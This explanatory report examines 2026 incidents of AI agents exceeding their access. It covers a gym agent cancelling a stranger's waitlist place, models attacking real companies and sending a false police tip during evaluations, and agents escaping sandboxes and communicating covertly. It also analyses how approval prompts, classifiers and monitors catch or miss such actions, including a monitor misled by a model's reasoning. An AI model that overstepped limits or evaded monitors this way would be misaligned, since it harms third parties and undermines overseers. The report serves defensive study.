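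The agents also found ways out of virtual machines and hidden ways to communicate with each other, according to an OpenAI statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). They did not find a route to the internet that they could easily use while hiding from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI strengthened its defences and resumed training on 1 October. It concluded that it shouldn't rely on sandboxes alone to contain highly capable models.

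An ordinary agent tests a sandbox far less severely than OpenAI's attacking agents did, since those ran on its strongest hacking models and were told to find a way out. When Anthropic scanned transcripts from its recent internal evaluations, which covered more than cybersecurity, it found no case of a model breaking through its sandbox software to reach something outside. It did find models exploiting mistakes in how staff had configured sandboxes, though none of these cases compromised outside systems. A company that runs a booking agent in a sandbox probably faces more risk from a badly chosen setting than from a sophisticated escape.

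### Replacing the live web with a copy

After the October cases, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. An earlier suspension had covered only cybersecurity tests and some others it considered high-risk. Search Engine Journal reported that the new suspension will last until Anthropic confirms that its security and monitoring measures reliably catch this kind of behaviour. The company has moved some public evaluations offline and dropped others. It has also restricted what Claude can do with its web tools, but it announced no change to web access in its customer products.

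OpenAI has gone further and built what it calls an offline world, which it described in October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Models in training still have browsers, coding tools and applications, but the web pages come from a large stored collection. The models can communicate only with agents that OpenAI has approved. According to IT-Online, OpenAI also said publicly after the Australian cases that it had blocked live access in the research environments involved and was serving saved pages there.

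An allowlist still exposes the website that the agent is supposed to use. Having the agent work from a stored copy protects that website too. If the Medicare model had worked from saved pages, it might still have failed to find the figure, but it would have had no government server to run commands on.

But the copy is less realistic. A saved booking page can't fill up while the agent is reading it or return an unexpected error from a live server. Simulated applications can imitate such events, but only those their designers thought of. UNN notes that nobody yet knows how well models will learn from the copy compared with the open internet. OpenAI says that training and most testing don't need the live internet, which implies that some tests do. Scores may also become harder to compare, since other developers normally run the public web search benchmarks on live websites.

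Anthropic suspects its models have a habit of mistaking unfamiliar websites for mock-ups, and practising offline could strengthen it. Developers would need to test for this before release.

Cutting off the internet also makes research slower and more expensive. An OpenAI security engineer, quoted anonymously by UNN, said that training runs need access to many resources and that thousands of researchers constantly change the environments. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, discussed physically separating the data centres from the internet, a stricter measure that would require research teams to work inside them. He doubted that the extra security would be worth it for a company that did this alone.

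Developers can accept these drawbacks in training because the model's answers don't have to change anything in the outside world. A customer's agent can use saved pages for research that doesn't need current information, but not to book a class, because only the studio's live server can reserve the place.

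## Do approval prompts and monitors catch overreach?

An agent that books a class has to use the studio's live server, which also holds other members' bookings. On the user's side, the last chance to protect those members comes just before the agent sends a request. The user can check the request when answering an approval prompt, or a monitor can check it without the user. A monitor is a program, often another AI model, that reviews an agent's actions and can flag or block them.

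### What the user learns from a prompt

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. OpenAI's browser agent Operator asked before sensitive actions such as placing an order, according to *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of how people supervise agents on websites with manipulative designs. A browser agent can't reasonably ask before every click, so its developer has to decide beforehand which actions are sensitive. Purchases are an obvious choice, but a developer might not think to include cancelling a free place on a waitlist.

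Even if the agent asks for approval, the user may not learn whose place it would cancel. A prompt that displays only the request would have shown Andrew a cancellation and perhaps a booking number, and he would have had no reason to know that the number belonged to a stranger. The agent had that information, since it told him afterwards that it had picked the person at the top of the list. A useful prompt would have asked whether to cancel that person's place. This requires the agent to include what it has read in the prompt, or the program around it to look up the booking.

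Agents often don't tell the user that a task would cause harm. *SEAM* (2026) tested computer-use agents on tasks where one page reveals that finishing the job would harm someone. An agent running a DeepSeek model received that page before its decision in every run, but it still confirmed the harmful action in 39% to 87% of runs, depending on where the information appeared. In three sets of runs, agents took the harmful action without telling the user about the harm in 76.7%, 50.3% and 14.5% of runs. In each set, they took the action and told the user about the harm in less than 2% of runs.

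The results were worse when the information was in an email that the agents didn't need to open for the task. They hardly ever opened it, and more than 90% of runs ended in harm. But one DeepSeek model that reasoned at length before acting opened the email in 48% of runs. It caused the harm in 14% of the runs where it had read the email and 88% of those where it hadn't. Some agents hold back when they have the facts, but a user who relies on the agent's account will often approve an action without knowing those facts.

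### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of approval prompts. The company attributes this to approval fatigue, in which people who repeatedly click "approve" stop paying attention to what they are accepting. Parkinson and colleagues cite the same figure when arguing that users tend to approve broad increases in an agent's authority so that work can continue. By August 2026 the rate had reached 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

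If 97 requests in 100 are harmless, a careful user will approve 97 of them, so a high approval rate doesn't show that people are careless. Better evidence comes from the plans that Claude Code showed users before starting work, 39% of which they rejected. Some of those rejections were probably about taste rather than safety, but they show that people will object when they can judge a whole plan. A quarter of interactive sessions began with approval prompts switched off.

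Anthropic also ran an experiment, which is better evidence than the approval rates. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The decline fits fatigue, but even the testers who had seen few prompts missed most of the dangerous commands. They may have been less careful than usual because a bad command in the test environment couldn't damage anything of their own. Anthropic was also arguing for a product that replaces the prompts. Still, the commands were clearly dangerous, and a cancellation with an unfamiliar booking number would be much harder to spot.

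Watching the agent work is difficult too. Many browser agents show their written plan beside a live view of the page. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, eight participants described switching between the two, and they often missed actions because the page changed too quickly. Some participants stopped the agent when it did something unexpected, and so avoided manipulative designs they hadn't noticed. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found in a preliminary study of 12 people that users often don't realise their supervision has lapsed, so asking them to be more careful may not help much.

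Close supervision also defeats the purpose of having an agent. One software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said that following the agent too closely turns a user into "more of a maintainer of AI". About half of the people surveyed for the same study set limits before the agent starts. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar and Passi, 2026) found a similar habit among 17 experienced developers, who set limits and planned with the agent as well as watching it and reviewing its work. A member who agrees on a plan to "book Tuesday and cancel nothing" makes one decision instead of dozens, though someone or something still has to check that the agent follows the plan.

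### A classifier that judges each action

In Claude Code's auto mode, an AI model called a classifier decides whether to allow or block an action before it runs. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026, and announced in October that it would extend the mode to most of its Claude apps.

The agent can read files and edit those inside the user's project without going through the classifier, because the user can review and reverse the edits. Commands, web requests and calls to outside tools first go through a quick filter, which answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, the classifier reviews it again, this time with reasoning, and makes the final decision. A blocked agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the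 program asks the user.

The classifier treats anything the agent chooses to do as unauthorised unless the user has asked for it. A question such as "can we fix this?" doesn't count as permission to fix it. By that standard, Andrew's question about whether the agent could move him up the waitlist didn't authorise a cancellation. In a similar example from Anthropic, a user says "cancel my job", meaning a program running on shared computers, and the agent tries to delete the job with the most similar name. Auto mode blocks this because the job may belong to someone else.

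Anthropic gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its actions. The agent therefore can't persuade the classifier to approve something, and text planted on a web page can't reach the classifier. In testing, the classifier also caught more overreach when it was given less text. But it sometimes lacks information it needs. For example, a member who asks to swap yoga for the Tuesday class has authorised a cancellation, but the classifier may receive only a booking number, which doesn't show whose booking the agent is cancelling. A fixed rule that looks up who holds the booking would work better here.

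Anthropic published these error rates for the original version:

| Test | Number of actions | Quick filter alone | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overreach missed | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Invented data thefts missed | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but lets more overreach through. That may be a sensible trade, since the quick filter alone would interrupt ordinary work about once every twelve actions. Even with a false alarm rate of 0.4%, a 100-action task has about a one in three chance of at least one wrong block, if the errors are independent. For this reason, a block sends the agent back to try something else instead of ending the session.

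The 17% is the most relevant figure here, because those 52 actions came from real sessions in which Claude had gone beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted. It is also the least certain, because with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who asks for a proposed code change to be "cleaned up" hasn't agreed to have its history overwritten. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* likewise warns that the classifier may allow risky actions when the user's intent is ambiguous.

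Auto mode did far better than the human testers in the experiment with 1,053 dangerous commands. It blocked 937 (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers caught only 6 that it had allowed, so using both would have raised the total to just 943. But those testers weren't reviewing carefully, and Anthropic still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

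Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. A grading model found serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of manual-approval sessions and 2.4% of auto-mode sessions. Users chose their own mode, so the groups may have differed in other ways, such as how risky their work was. All these figures come from programming. Anthropic hasn't published an error rate for bookings or forms, where the people at risk are often strangers to the user.

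### Tests on the 2026 incidents

The attacks on real companies during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests allow a harder trial of its monitors. None of these monitors had been running at the time, but Anthropic later ran them over the transcripts of three of the four incidents.

After the incidents, Anthropic built a live monitor that checks for a model trying to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. The monitor blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic reports that its live blocking monitors "reliably" catch the behaviour in these incidents, but gives no rate. A booking agent is supposed to have internet access, so its monitor would need a different warning sign.

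The company also tested the classifiers that stop its released models from helping with hacking. They would have blocked all three incidents almost immediately, probably because the instructions described an attack. When applied only to the model's actions, they still flagged more than 40% of its turns in each transcript. Testers switch these classifiers off because they also block legitimate security exercises. The classifiers would be less useful if an agent running an errand did harm with an ordinary cancellation request.

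Auto mode and a monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards had more mixed results:

| Check | Opus 4.7 | Mythos 5 | Research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode: actions it would have blocked | 55% | 66% | 7% |
| Later review: actions flagged | About 50% | About 1% | Incident flagged, but no rate given |
| Later review without the model's reasoning | Not reported | About 50% | Would probably have missed the incident |

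Anthropic concludes that auto mode would have stopped the Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 incidents but would not reliably have stopped the third. Blocking 55% or 66% of actions can be enough, because an attack takes many steps and repeated blocks bring in the user. When Anthropic re-ran the models from the point of a block, Opus 4.7 generally left the real company alone, while Mythos 5 often tried similar actions and was blocked again. These experiments were too limited to establish how often either model would eventually have succeeded.

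The research model's attack got past auto mode largely because it resembled an ordinary hacking exercise, which auto mode's instructions allow. The model rarely resumed the attack after being blocked, but the block rate was only 7%, too low to rely on.

The review monitor failed on Mythos 5 for a different reason. The model's reasoning repeatedly described the internet as simulated, so the monitor classified the attack as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning from the monitor's input and left the actions and their results, the share of flagged actions rose from about 1% to about 50%. The monitor had relied too heavily on Claude's stated beliefs, as had the company's first report on the incidents.

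Removing the reasoning from every transcript can hide harm, however. In the research model's case, the monitor raised the alarm only because the model's reasoning described the harm, which wasn't clear from the actions alone. A developer could run one monitor with the reasoning and another without it, and investigate when either raises an alarm. On this evidence, the pair would have caught all three incidents, though it would also have raised more false alarms.

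Later review can't prevent an action. If it finds a cancelled booking after the class has taken place, it is too late to restore the booking. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent its false murder tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, according to Search Engine Journal. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Before the summer's incidents, Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, after the runs had finished. It has since expanded its monitoring.

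### A perfect score on known cases

In October, Anthropic tested its newer measures for detecting and preventing overreach on the website cases it had just disclosed, including the police tip and the university intrusion, and the measures blocked all of them. They now cover most of the company's evaluations and internal use of its most advanced models.

This is encouraging, since the cases ranged from a mistaken form submission to running commands on a server, and a monitor designed to detect only hacking might have missed the form submission. But the test was easy. If the developers knew about the cases when they built or adjusted the measures, they could make sure the measures covered them. The list also contains only behaviour that someone had already found, so it is less likely to include overreach that is hard to detect, which the monitor is most likely to miss.

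The number of cases also matters, because a monitor that misses one case in ten would still catch ten independent cases in a row about 35% of the time. A perfect score also doesn't reflect how much ordinary work the measures block, since a monitor that stopped everything would get the same score. Anthropic isn't treating the result as proof, since it didn't restore live internet access to its internal evaluations when it announced the result.

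Anthropic used a better method for auto mode. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic some of the attacks that got past the classifier. Anthropic improved the classifier, and Apollo tested it again on other attacks that Anthropic had no access to. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

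Those attacks were deliberately malicious, so 7% isn't the miss rate for an agent on an ordinary errand. But the test shows that the improvement carried over to unfamiliar attacks, though it was far from complete. No one has published a comparable result for the October measures. A fair test for a booking agent would mix overreach that the monitor's developers hadn't seen with many ordinary bookings and cancellations.

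### Actions that the agent can't take back

Since every check misses something, it matters whether someone can repair the damage. Auto mode lets the agent edit project files without a check because the user can restore them, and it looks for unsaved work before allowing a command that might discard it. On a website, the agent often can't undo what it has done.

A dry run, in which the software reports what a request would change without making the change, can sometimes show the effect of an action in advance. For the waitlist, the dry run could have shown that the request would remove another customer and move Andrew from fourth to third. That would have answered his question without anyone losing a place. If the booking system didn't offer dry runs, the program around the agent could have looked up the booking and described the likely effect, but it couldn't have confirmed that the server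 would accept the cancellation.

A delay gives people time to step in. The program could hold a cancellation for ten minutes and tell the user whose place it is about to cancel. It should still send bookings at once, because a popular class may fill up while the request waits. The delay helps only if the user reads the message, but a single notice about a cancellation is easier to take in than the fiftieth approval prompt of the day.

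Undo is the most useful of these protections when it works, but it has to restore what the person lost. In the gym case, putting the stranger back on the waitlist would not have been enough, because they would have been behind Andrew. Undo also has to happen quickly. If the person who moved up to first had been given a place in the class, restoring the original order would have meant taking that place away.

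In the studio errand, the member can undo this Tuesday's booking by cancelling it. The yoga cancellation can be undone only until someone else takes the place, and the member has no legitimate way to rebook the stranger. An agent's program could sort actions this way before the errand starts and require approval for any that can't be dependably undone. Other overreach can't be undone at all. Services Australia can change a password that a model has read, but it can't make the model's operator return the only copy of a file's contents.

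Parkinson and colleagues describe a 2026 proposal called the Irreversibility Budget, which adds up the lasting loss from each action and limits the total over a period. An agent with this budget could make plenty of bookings but few cancellations. The limit would stop it from emptying a waitlist, though the first person removed would still lose their place. Preventing that loss requires a check before the first cancellation. If the check is a prompt, it should show who would be affected, or at least that the booking isn't the user's own.

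## What can the owners of websites do?

The studio's server makes the final decision on every request, so it could have protected the stranger's place whatever the member's agent tried. A check on the server also applies to every visitor, including agents whose users have installed no safeguards of their own.

### Adding the missing checks

The studio's server already identifies the logged-in member. It also has to compare the class date with the seven-day window, and the name on a booking with the member who is cancelling it:

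```
for every request:
    member = the member logged in to this session

to book a class:
    class = look up class_number in the studio's records
    if class exists, has a free place and starts within the next 7 days:
        book a place for member
    otherwise:
        refuse and state the booking rules

to cancel a booking:
    booking = look up booking_number in the studio's records
    if booking exists and booking.member = member:
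        cancel it
    otherwise:
        refuse and say that members can cancel only their own bookings

for any other request:
    refuse
```

The server takes the member's identity from the session and the date from its own records, because an agent that writes its own requests can put any name or date in them. The last rule denies by default, as OWASP advises. The server gives the same reply for someone else's booking number as for one that doesn't exist, so the agent can't use the replies to find out which numbers are real.

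Website owners should make refusals clear, because an agent that bypassed the page stating a rule may not have seen it. In Anthropic's re-runs of the Opus 4.7 incident, a notice that access was not permitted prevented most of the model's actions against the company.

A studio also has receptionists, who need to cancel other people's bookings. If hundreds of studios share the software, giving every receptionist that power would let a receptionist at one studio cancel bookings at another. OWASP prefers rules based on relationships, which would let receptionists cancel bookings only at the studio where they work.

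Developers who write a separate permission check for each function can easily forget one, as apparently happened with waitlist removals at the real gym. OWASP therefore recommends tools that apply permission checks across a whole application.

The studio could also stop using booking numbers for cancellations. The member's browser would send only the class number, and the server would look up that member's booking for that class, so the request could not refer to someone else's booking.

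### Limiting the damage from a missed check

*Preventing Web Application Access Control Abuse* (2023), an advisory by the US cyber security agency CISA, ASD and the US National Security Agency, covers this type of flaw. Besides a check on every request, it recommends replacing simple record numbers with long random ones. If bookings are numbered in order, anyone can guess the next number, whereas a standard random identifier has about 5 × 10³⁶ possible values. But random identifiers don't help if the server reveals them, for example in a waitlist it sends to every member's browser. OWASP says they are generally not enough by themselves.

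Limits on the number of requests slow down an agent that is guessing identifiers or copying a whole database. They would not have protected the person at the top of Andrew's waitlist, because the agent needed only one cancellation. A limit of three cancellations a day per member would have protected most of the others.

Narrow tokens help when a website has to give every visitor a credential. The local government whose property map Mythos 5 queried could have issued a token that only allowed drawing the map, with the server refusing any request for the underlying data. ASD's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* (2026), in its edition for medium-sized businesses, recommends running public services under accounts with the minimum privileges and blocking unnecessary traffic between the services. These measures would matter more in a case like the Medicare one, because they limit which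 files and other systems a model can reach if it manages to run commands on a server.

Logs can reveal unauthorized requests, whether they fail or succeed. CISA suggests alerts for attempts to tamper with requests, and notes that repeated "forbidden" and "not found" errors often mean that someone is trying one identifier after another. But if the server doesn't check whether a user is allowed to cancel a booking, it records an unauthorized cancellation as a success. To catch that, the log has to include who cancelled the booking and whose it was, and the software has to raise an alert when someone other than the booking's owner or a staff member cancels it.

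The booking system should also keep a record of each cancelled place and its position in the queue, so that staff can restore it. It should email the person who held the place, too. According to IBTimes UK, nothing suggests that anyone told the gym member why their booking had disappeared. A cancellation email would have given them a chance to object before the class.

Developers can test the repair with two accounts by making a booking with one and trying to cancel it with the other. CISA warns that some automatic scanners can't detect this kind of flaw and that others may need custom rules to do so. Duarte and colleagues found that AI agents can do better if someone directs them well.

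Mozilla reported that one release of its Firefox browser fixed 271 flaws that Claude Mythos had identified (ASD, 2026). But Mozilla has security engineers who can sort real flaws from false alarms, and a small booking company may not. The tests should run on a copy of the system with invented members, because an agent testing the live system could cancel real people's bookings, as Andrew's agent did.

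### What governments advise

ASD published a notice on 11 August 2026, the day after the ABC's report on the gym. It told individuals to keep agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to review their actions, particularly where other people or outside services are involved. It told organisations that develop websites to use AI to scan their software for vulnerabilities and to have "appropriate authentication processes for users".

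The last item doesn't address the gym's problem. Andrew's agent was using his account with his permission, so with stronger authentication the gym's website would have confirmed that the request came from Andrew and still cancelled the stranger's place. The 2023 advisory gives website developers better advice because it also recommends authorisation checks.

The notice also refers to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which ASD wrote with agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. This guidance for organisations that build or run agents recommends short-lived credentials, limits on how much an agent can do, and human approval for actions that are costly or hard to reverse. The designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Until standards mature, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly.

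Much of this guidance also makes sense for websites. One of its examples is a customer support agent whose permissions the system checks only at start-up. When an attacker takes over one of its components, the agent can still use sensitive account functions, because the system relies on the start-up check. A website that checks a member only at login makes the same mistake. The agencies recommend checking identity and authorisation for each request.

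ASD's one-page version of the advice for small businesses tells them to turn off websites and features they don't need. It also tells them to ask whoever maintains the rest whether the software is supported, whether it gets security updates promptly, and how quickly they would notice a break-in. An update can't fix a missing permission check until someone discovers the problem, so a studio owner could also ask the supplier to show that one member can't cancel another's booking.

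### Signed requests

A server can also treat agents differently from people if it can recognise them. Websites have traditionally identified automated visitors by the name in their requests, which anyone can copy, and by their network addresses, which cloud companies share and reassign. Web Bot Auth is a proposed standard that replaces both with a cryptographic signature:

1. The agent's operator creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key and publishes the public key at a web address it controls.
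2. The agent adds a signature to each request, made with the private key, along with an expiry time and the address of the public key.
3. The website, or a company that handles its traffic, fetches the public key and checks the signature.

A valid signature proves that someone who holds a key published at a particular address signed the message. The website can then recognise the same agent service on later visits, and allow, limit or block it. The draft standard *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) states that a valid signature does not establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether the request is authorised.

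The signature may also cover less than a website owner would expect. If it covers only the site's domain, which is the minimum, anyone who intercepts a signed request can attach the signature to a different request to the same site until it expires. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the draft recommends an expiry of no more than 24 hours, while Cloudflare, a company that protects and delivers websites, suggests about a minute. For a booking or cancellation, an agent can also sign the request's type, path and contents.

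Some large companies already use the system. Amazon's agent service and OpenAI's ChatGPT agent sign their requests, and Cloudflare checks signatures across its network. Google signs only some requests and calls its implementation experimental. Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory* rates the standard as in early production and still niche on the open web. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, adopted the draft as a working document only in September 2026.

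### Showing whom an agent acts for

A signature that identifies ChatGPT agent doesn't identify the customer using it. Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access* uses Cloudflare's example of Ezra, an assistant who runs errands for four clients, to explain the problem. If one client has Ezra guess passwords at a bank, the bank can only ban Ezra, which also locks out the other three.

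In November 2026, Cloudflare and Tools for Humanity, the company behind the World ID identity credential, proposed Trusted Agent Delegation, which would let a website ask for more identification as the risk rises. At the lowest level, the agent would identify only itself. At higher levels, the site could ask for an identifier that lasts for one session, one that follows the user's account across sessions, or one tied to a unique person, such as a government ID. If the site reported an abusive user, the agent's operator would have to act against that user.

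Cloudflare already has an early version of one part, which lets a site block one user by a scrambled identifier without blocking everyone else who uses the same agent. The rest is a proposal with no timetable, and *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the coalition behind it has not named its members. Both companies also sell products that would benefit. A permanent identifier could let websites follow a person from one service to another, which is a large loss of privacy for a small task like booking a gym class.

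The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024, lets a service offer tools, such as "list classes" and "book a class", that any compatible agent can call. Its authorisation rules build on OAuth's delegated tokens. The service has to check that a token is meant for it, so a token for the user's calendar won't work at the gym. But MCP makes authorisation optional, and even when a token is valid, the service must still check whose booking the agent wants to cancel.

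Payment companies want stronger proof because someone has to bear the cost of a disputed purchase. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay, both from October 2025, use Web Bot Auth to help shops tell shopping agents from malicious bots, according to Observer's *Matthew Prince Wants Cloudflare to Gatekeep the Agentic Web* (2026). Google's Agent Payments Protocol has the user sign a mandate, which can cover an exact basket and price or set conditions for a later purchase. Another protocol, x402, lets a program attach a payment to a web request. It could have let Mythos 5 pay for the property data, but only a server that refuses unpaid requests would have made it pay.

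| Method | What it proves | To whom | Use in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | A holder of a published key signed the request | The website or the company handling its traffic | Some large companies; niche on the open web |
| Trusted Agent Delegation | Which session, account or person is behind the agent | The website | Proposal, with one part in early access |
| MCP authorisation | The user gave the agent's program access | The service offering the tools | OpenAI, Google and Microsoft support MCP; authorisation is optional |
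| Visa and Mastercard schemes | A recognised agent is making the purchase | The shop and the card network | Early; live payments in some countries |
| Google's payment protocol | The user approved the purchase or its conditions | The shop and the payment companies | Early |
| x402 | A payment accompanies the request | The website | Early |

Agent payments may spread slowly because many users don't trust agents with their money. Biometric Update cites a survey of 2,026 American adults by the fraud prevention company SEON, in which 68% said they used an agent for a personal task at least once a week, but half were uncomfortable letting one use their card details. These payment schemes also don't help websites that offer something free, such as a place on a waitlist.

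### A known agent can still use a missing check

The gym's server could already identify the cancellation as coming from Andrew's account. If his agent had also signed the request and shown that Andrew had authorised it to manage his bookings, the server would still have removed the stranger. Identifying the sender helps only if the server uses that information to refuse requests the sender isn't allowed to make.

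Identification helps more after something has gone wrong. The Philadelphia police learned where the false murder tip came from only when Anthropic told them. If the request had been signed, they could have traced it to one of Anthropic's agents the same day. Services Australia might also have noticed OpenAI's agent in its logs if the agent had signed its requests. This works only if developers sign requests from their test agents as well as their products, and site owners read their logs.

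Signing is also voluntary. Someone who runs OpenClaw at home can leave out the signature, and an operator with a bad reputation can publish a new key at a new address. Meunier and Major say their protocol is for honest clients that want websites to recognise them.

### Blocking agents or giving them an interface

Some owners want to keep agents out altogether. According to Tools for Humanity, Amazon and banks such as JPMorgan Chase have blocked them. In September 2026 Cloudflare introduced a preset that blocks user-directed agents on any page with an advert, according to PYMNTS's *Cloudflare Blocks AI Agents From Ad-Supported Pages*. Publishers that depend on advertising have a reason to want this, since banner adverts don't lead agents to buy anything.

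A gym has less reason to block agents, because an agent that books a class for a paying member brings it business. Blocking also works best against agents that identify themselves, which probably cause the least trouble. An agent working in the member's own browser, with the member's cookies, can be hard to tell from the member. Bryan Becker of Cloudflare argues that if well-behaved agents don't get enough access, users will switch to ones that ignore the rules. Cloudflare sells tools for letting agents in, but the argument is still good. Blocking every agent also doesn't fix a missing check, because a person can still send the same request.

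Website owners can instead give agents their own interface, through an ordinary API or MCP. A studio could offer three operations: list the classes, book one, and cancel the member's own place. The descriptions of these operations could state the seven-day rule. Websites have long used a file called robots.txt to tell automated visitors which pages to avoid, but owners can't use it to tell an agent that it may book a class but not cancel one.

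An interface like this gives agents fewer reasons to improvise and lets the studio issue tokens that can only make bookings. It also adds code to maintain. Unless the new operations and the old website use the same checks, the studio has two systems that can each have a gap, and an agent refused by one may try the other. The studio should therefore fix the server before it builds an interface for agents.

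### Businesses that rent their booking software

Most small studios can't follow this advice, because another company writes and runs their booking system. CISA says such flaws are hard to prevent outside the development process, since every application has its own rules. It advises organisations that host their own software to review and test its authorisation checks, but its main advice to those that rent software is to choose a reputable supplier.

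A business that hosts software it can't change can still put a gateway in front of it that refuses bad requests. The gateway can enforce a booking window fairly easily if it can look up the date of the class. Ownership is harder to enforce, because the gateway has to find out who holds each booking. A studio whose booking page is on the supplier's own website usually can't add a gateway, and it can't choose whether to block agents there either.

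One advantage of renting, though, is that every studio gets the repair as soon as the supplier fixes the flaw. Until then, they all have the same flaw. ASD's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks*, in its edition for large organisations, recommends rented services whose providers are responsible for fixing vulnerabilities quickly. CISA advises software companies to set up a way for outsiders to report flaws, which would let an agent's user report what the agent has found. Andrew had his agent email the supplier, and IBTimes UK wrote that the software now has one fewer weakness, but didn't say who confirmed it.

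A studio that hears of such a flaw can ask the supplier when it will be fixed. Until then, it can turn off online cancellation, if the software allows that, and take cancellations by phone. This takes staff time and annoys members, but it protects their places. If the supplier won't fix the flaw, ASD advises considering a change of supplier, which for a small gym can mean moving every membership and payment record to a new system.

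## Who is legally responsible when an agent exceeds its access?

A member who loses a place, or a business that has to repair its website, may want to hold someone else responsible for the harm. Courts have barely begun to deal with such claims. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, an August 2026 ruling on a shopping agent, Judge Smith (2026) noted that there was "little to no existing caselaw" on who is responsible for what AI agents do.

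### What each party could have foreseen

Four parties could share responsibility: the user, the maker of the agent software, the developer of the model and the owner of the website. In the gym case, these were Andrew, Peter Steinberger, Anthropic, and the gym with its software supplier. One company can fill several of these roles. In the Medicare case, OpenAI set the task, ran the agent and developed the model.

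| Party in the gym case | What it could have foreseen | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew | Little at first, but more once the agent reported a way past the booking window | Told the agent to leave other people's bookings alone |
| Steinberger | That a model with a user's login might go beyond the request | Made the program ask before actions that affect other people |
| Anthropic | That its models sometimes work around obstacles | Trained the model to stop, and tested whether it did |
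| The gym and its supplier | That someone would eventually send a request the page doesn't offer | Checked who held each booking |

The supplier could have prevented the harm most reliably, since one check would have protected every member from every agent. But a missing check doesn't give anyone permission to cancel a stranger's place, just as an unlocked door doesn't permit anyone to enter a house. Andrew's position also changed during the errand, because by the time he asked about the waitlist, he had reason to expect that the agent might ignore the gym's rules.

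### Australian offences that depend on knowledge

Two offences in Australia's Criminal Code fit the gym case best. Section 478.1 makes it an offence to intentionally cause access to restricted data, or a change to it, knowing that the access or change is unauthorised. Restricted data means data behind an access control system, such as a login. The maximum penalty is two years in prison.

Section 477.2 covers unauthorised changes that impair data, with a maximum penalty of ten years in prison. The person must again know that the change is unauthorised, and must be reckless about whether it will impair access to the data or the data's reliability, security or operation.

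The cancellation changed a gym record that Andrew had no right to change. He may count as having caused the change, because under the Code a person causes a change if their conduct substantially contributes to it. Knowledge is harder to establish, because Andrew had asked whether the agent could move him up and learned about the cancellation only afterwards. IBTimes UK wrote that the knowledge, "if it existed anywhere", was in a program. Only people and companies can be convicted under the Code, and Steinberger and Anthropic knew nothing about the errand. The reports mention no charges.

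The law firm Shumaker expects that wherever liability depends on what a person "knows" or "intends", courts will have to decide whose knowledge and intent to attach to an agent's actions.

If the agent had asked first and Andrew had knowingly approved cancelling a stranger's place, he would have lost his best defence. A user who clicks "approve" without reading is harder to convict, because knowledge under the Code means actual awareness, so carelessness is not enough. The offences therefore give users little reason to read their agents' prompts.

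The Medicare case raises the same problem for a company. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, the agent broke no current law. The federal police told a parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. This doesn't establish that there was no offence, and no court has considered the question.

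Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said nobody should be able to argue that they "did not know the computer was loaded". The government is considering a separate offence of failing to prevent serious misconduct by an AI system, but has not published a draft. Offences of this kind usually depend on whether a company took proper precautions, so prosecutors might not have to prove that anyone at OpenAI knew about the intrusion while it was happening.

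### The US hacking statute

The main federal law against hacking in the United States is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). It creates crimes, but it also lets victims sue. Smith lists what a company like Amazon has to show in such a lawsuit:

1. The defendant intentionally accessed a computer.
2. The defendant had no authorisation or exceeded it.
3. The defendant obtained information by doing so.
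4. The information came from a "protected computer", which includes any computer used in interstate commerce.
5. The losses came to at least $5,000 within a year.

In Van Buren v. United States (2021), the Supreme Court narrowed the second requirement. A Georgia police sergeant had looked up a licence plate in a police database for money. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access because he was entitled to use the database, even though his purpose was forbidden. *Tool or Intruder* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, explains that people exceed their access when they obtain information from areas that are off limits to them, such as restricted files or databases.

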